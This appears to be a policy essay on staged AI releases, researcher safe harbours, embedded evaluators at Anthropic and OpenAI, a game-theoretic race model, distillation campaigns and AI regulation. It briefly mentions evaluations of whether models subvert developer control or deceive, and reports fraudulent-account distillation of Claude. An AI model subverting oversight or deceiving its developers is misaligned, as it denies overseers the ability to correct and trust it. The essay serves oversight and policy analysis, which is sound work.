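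Companies ran access programmes for researchers, but applicants with connections at the company seemed more likely to be accepted. Much of the evidence for these effects comes from informal discussions among the researchers who wrote the paper and their colleagues, so it is better evidence of what researchers feared companies would do than of how often companies did it.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend the researcher's account. Attackers might pose as researchers to gain these protections, so the paper suggests that trusted universities or non-profits could vouch for accounts, or that companies could give suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

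Better monitoring has made the problem harder since 2024. A researcher looking for jailbreaks sends the same requests as an attacker, so an effective account review will catch both. GPT-6 Astra also refuses more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged, so a researcher whose tests trigger that flag could unknowingly measure a more cautious model than other people get.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still called for safe harbours against both lawsuits and suspensions. These would protect only researchers who show that they kept to set conditions. The paper points out that developers could offer most of this protection by contract, without waiting for a law. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offer some of it. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators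 who follow rules on safety, privacy and disclosure.

According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI opened a public channel in 2026 for reporting safety failures in its models' behaviour, which ordinary programmes for reporting software flaws rarely cover. A channel like this helps when a researcher finds the kind of problem the company is looking for, but a safe harbour would also protect research that the company does not want done.

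### Evaluators inside the companies

A few organisations gained much deeper access in the autumn of 2026. The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

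Anthropic promised in September to embed evaluators, and on 15 October it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks. It also cites Irene Solaiman, who wrote about levels of release in 2023 and now leads policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

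METR published its first findings three weeks later and showed some real independence by publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

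Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is certainly a commercial reason, and it could also be a safety reason, since faster rivals may be more dangerous. METR was still able to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

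OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception.

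Altman had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

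Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but wrote that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee with a concern is less likely to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic is paying one of its embedded evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

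Embedded evaluators can answer questions that black-box tests can't. But the companies choose them, and only a handful of organisations take part. A university researcher who wants to test how a chatbot treats Farsi speakers still depends on the public product and its terms of service.

### Small firms, users abroad and the head start

Vetted firms gain most from staging, but how much they gain depends on what they are allowed to do with the model. Google limits its Fairwind partners to defensive security and academic research, so early access makes their systems safer without directly helping them sell more. The roughly 20 partners approved for GPT-5.6 had fewer limits and could use the model for ordinary work, through the API and Codex, 13 days before their competitors. Thirteen days is a small advantage, but a company that gets it with every new model will repeatedly have better tools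 than its rivals.

Small firms can find it hard to join such programmes. A bank has a security team that can meet Google's requirements for individual logins and staff tracking, but a software company with eight employees may have nobody whose job is security. The smaller company still benefits when a larger partner uses the model to fix Linux or a web browser, because everyone receives the fix. It gets no such help with the code it wrote itself, and attackers may have an equally capable open model within months.

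Hosting gives small firms access to models they couldn't run themselves, but it also makes them depend on one supplier. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, businesses that had built products on it lost access to the model for 19 days.

Users outside the United States face the greatest uncertainty. Google opened Bard in two countries a few weeks before the rest. In June 2026, a government order made access depend on nationality, and only US organisations could use the successor to Mythos 5 when it came out in September. A German hospital and an American one may run the same vulnerable software, but only the American one could apply for the best tool for checking it. Open-weight models are the obvious protection against such restrictions. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) accepts on behalf of OpenAI that open models suit customers who need to keep data or control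 in their own country.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that national AI safety institutes or similar bodies, rather than developers, decide who can use AI systems. They would sort systems into three tiers, and a system's most worrying feature would determine its tier. Anyone could use the lowest tier anonymously, while the highest would be limited to vetted organisations with a legitimate need. This would remove one conflict of interest, because regulators don't profit from choosing one customer over another. The June order suggests it could introduce a different one, since a national regulator may favour its own country's firms.

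### A model of the race

Whether staging makes AI development safer overall depends partly on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of companies or countries racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=1$, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

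Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

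$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},\qquad P(\text{disaster})=1-\frac{\mu}{en}\qquad(\mu<en)$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a team cut its level by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01, a gain worth 0.005, but the added risk would exactly cancel that gain. The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu=1$, calculated from the model's formulas.

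| Enmity and knowledge | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, nobody's capability known | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Enmity 1, everybody's capability known | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Enmity 0.5, nobody's capability known | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Enmity 0.5, everybody's capability known | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, and so, surprisingly, does knowing where each team stands. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions, while a team that doesn't know its position has less reason to, because it may be well ahead.

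Staged releases let rivals learn how far ahead a developer is before customers can benefit. Google published Gemini 4 Carbon's scores two weeks before customers got access, when almost nobody could use the model. But a developer that gets publicity and some revenue from a restricted release loses less by delaying the wider one, so it has less reason to cut safety.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and no regulator. Real developers release a new language model every few weeks and can learn from a bad one. The assumptions fit a race to build a system that would give its owner a decisive lead much better than a race to sell chatbots.

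Later papers disagree about whether the danger of a catastrophe would deter developers from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not, however large the catastrophe, if the winner gains enough and everyone shares the harm. A laboratory that waits can still suffer from a disaster that its rival causes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, because people overestimate the prize and racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, visible restraint by one developer has some value even before the others agree to anything.

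### Shorter tests and rivals' releases

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers of its next model, o3, had less than a week. Testers had spent up to six months on GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed competition for the shorter tests.

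OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods. Automation can run a fixed set of questions faster, but it is less clear that it can replace an expert following their curiosity for two months, as the GPT-4 tester described.

The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported a new clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this a race to the bottom, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. As conditions for any adjustment, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce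 the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause, on the grounds that its contribution to the danger would be small if a rival had already created it. This repeats the argument from marginal risk and has the same weakness. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. In the race model, teams similarly reduce their safety precautions a little in response to one another until none gains by reducing them further.

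The events of 2026 only partly fit this picture. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, slowed Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic and Google. Precautions also spread between companies. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April, and Google, OpenAI and Z.ai later did something similar with their own models. Altman's promise about evaluators followed Anthropic's. A company can lose customers or goodwill if it looks less careful than its rivals, at least while the public is paying attention.

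But most of these steps delay the use of a model, not the development of the next one. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after opening Argon to subscribers, so work on Carbon must have continued while Argon went through its stages. Staging may give defenders time without slowing the race at all. OpenAI's pauses in August were different because they interrupted training.

### Copying a model through its answers

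Distillation limits how long a developer's lead lasts, because a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers without having its weights.

Anthropic reported in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that three Chinese companies had distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as reported by Anthropic |
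|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Stanford needed only 52,000 examples to turn LLaMA into Alpaca, a passable assistant. That is about a three-hundredth of the 16 million exchanges in these campaigns. Spread evenly, the exchanges come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Limits on each account therefore do little, and Anthropic has to look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the campaigns also show how poorly a geographical restriction works against a determined company.

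The figures include only exchanges that Anthropic detected and attributed. They don't measure how much of Claude's ability the three companies acquired. Moonshot and DeepSeek do serious research of their own, and their models would be good without Claude.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy its models, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. A staged release can delay such copying for as long as only vetted users have access, which was 13 days for Google's latest models. After that, any answer the model gives the public could be used to train a copy, which may not keep the original's guardrails.

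If followers can soon copy the leader's model through distillation, being first is worth less, which should weaken the incentive to race. But the threat of copying also gives the leader a reason to restrict access, hide the model's reasoning and watch its customers more closely, all of which hurt honest researchers.

### Revenue or public safety

Critics have suspected since GPT-2 that developers call models dangerous as a way to market them, or host them to protect revenue. Most restrictions, including blocks on distillation and vetted access for security teams, serve both safety and revenue, so they aren't enough to establish a developer's motive.

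Decisions that cost the developer money are better evidence of its motives. Anthropic's record-keeping and strict guardrails for Fable 5 annoyed paying customers, and OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that cared only about revenue would have done neither, unless it feared that a scandal or a government order would cost it more.

The evidence on the other side comes from cases where openness would have done the public little harm but hurt the company. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable 5's help with building advanced AI and its redactions of METR's evidence both disadvantaged competitors. Google was slow to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it risked little except criticism by reporting.

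On balance, the suspicion that developers host models for revenue rather than safety is too broad, since safety clearly affected some releases in 2026. But it is a good reason not to let developers judge alone, because when safety and revenue favored the same decision, outsiders had only the company's word for which came first.

### Rules for everyone

A safety rule that binds every team could remove the advantage of doing less safety work. In the race model with two teams, $\mu=e=1$ and nobody's capability known, suppose a regulator requires a safety level of at least 0.8. Each team still wins half the races, but the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 per cent. If the rule binds only one team, the other does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.69. The chance of disaster is then about 27 per cent, which is still lower than with no rule, but the team bound by the rule loses about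 61 per cent of the races.

This helps explain why a developer might ask for regulation. In September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and wrote that frontier laboratories currently "largely set their own rules". He wanted the rules to cover only the few laboratories with the most capable systems, to avoid burdening small firms. That would protect newcomers, but it would also exempt a fast follower until it had nearly caught up.

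The existing rules mostly require disclosure and don't set a minimum level of safety. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, a stage that staged release leaves out. Google's delay in documenting Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this law had it been in force.

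A developer writes its own framework under SB 53, so it can weaken the framework and then comply with it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. But the law does mean that a developer can be fined for breaking its promises, in addition to being embarrassed.

The EU code is more detailed. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, under which makers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of a leading model by the time they release it. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework in May to meet both the Californian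 law and the European code, which suggests that rules in two places can shape a company's practice everywhere.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

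The six companies in the Accord are supposed to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. All six are American, so the Accord leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which lead much of the progress in open-weight models. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If so, a company can meet the December deadline with auditors who can't speak freely to its staff.
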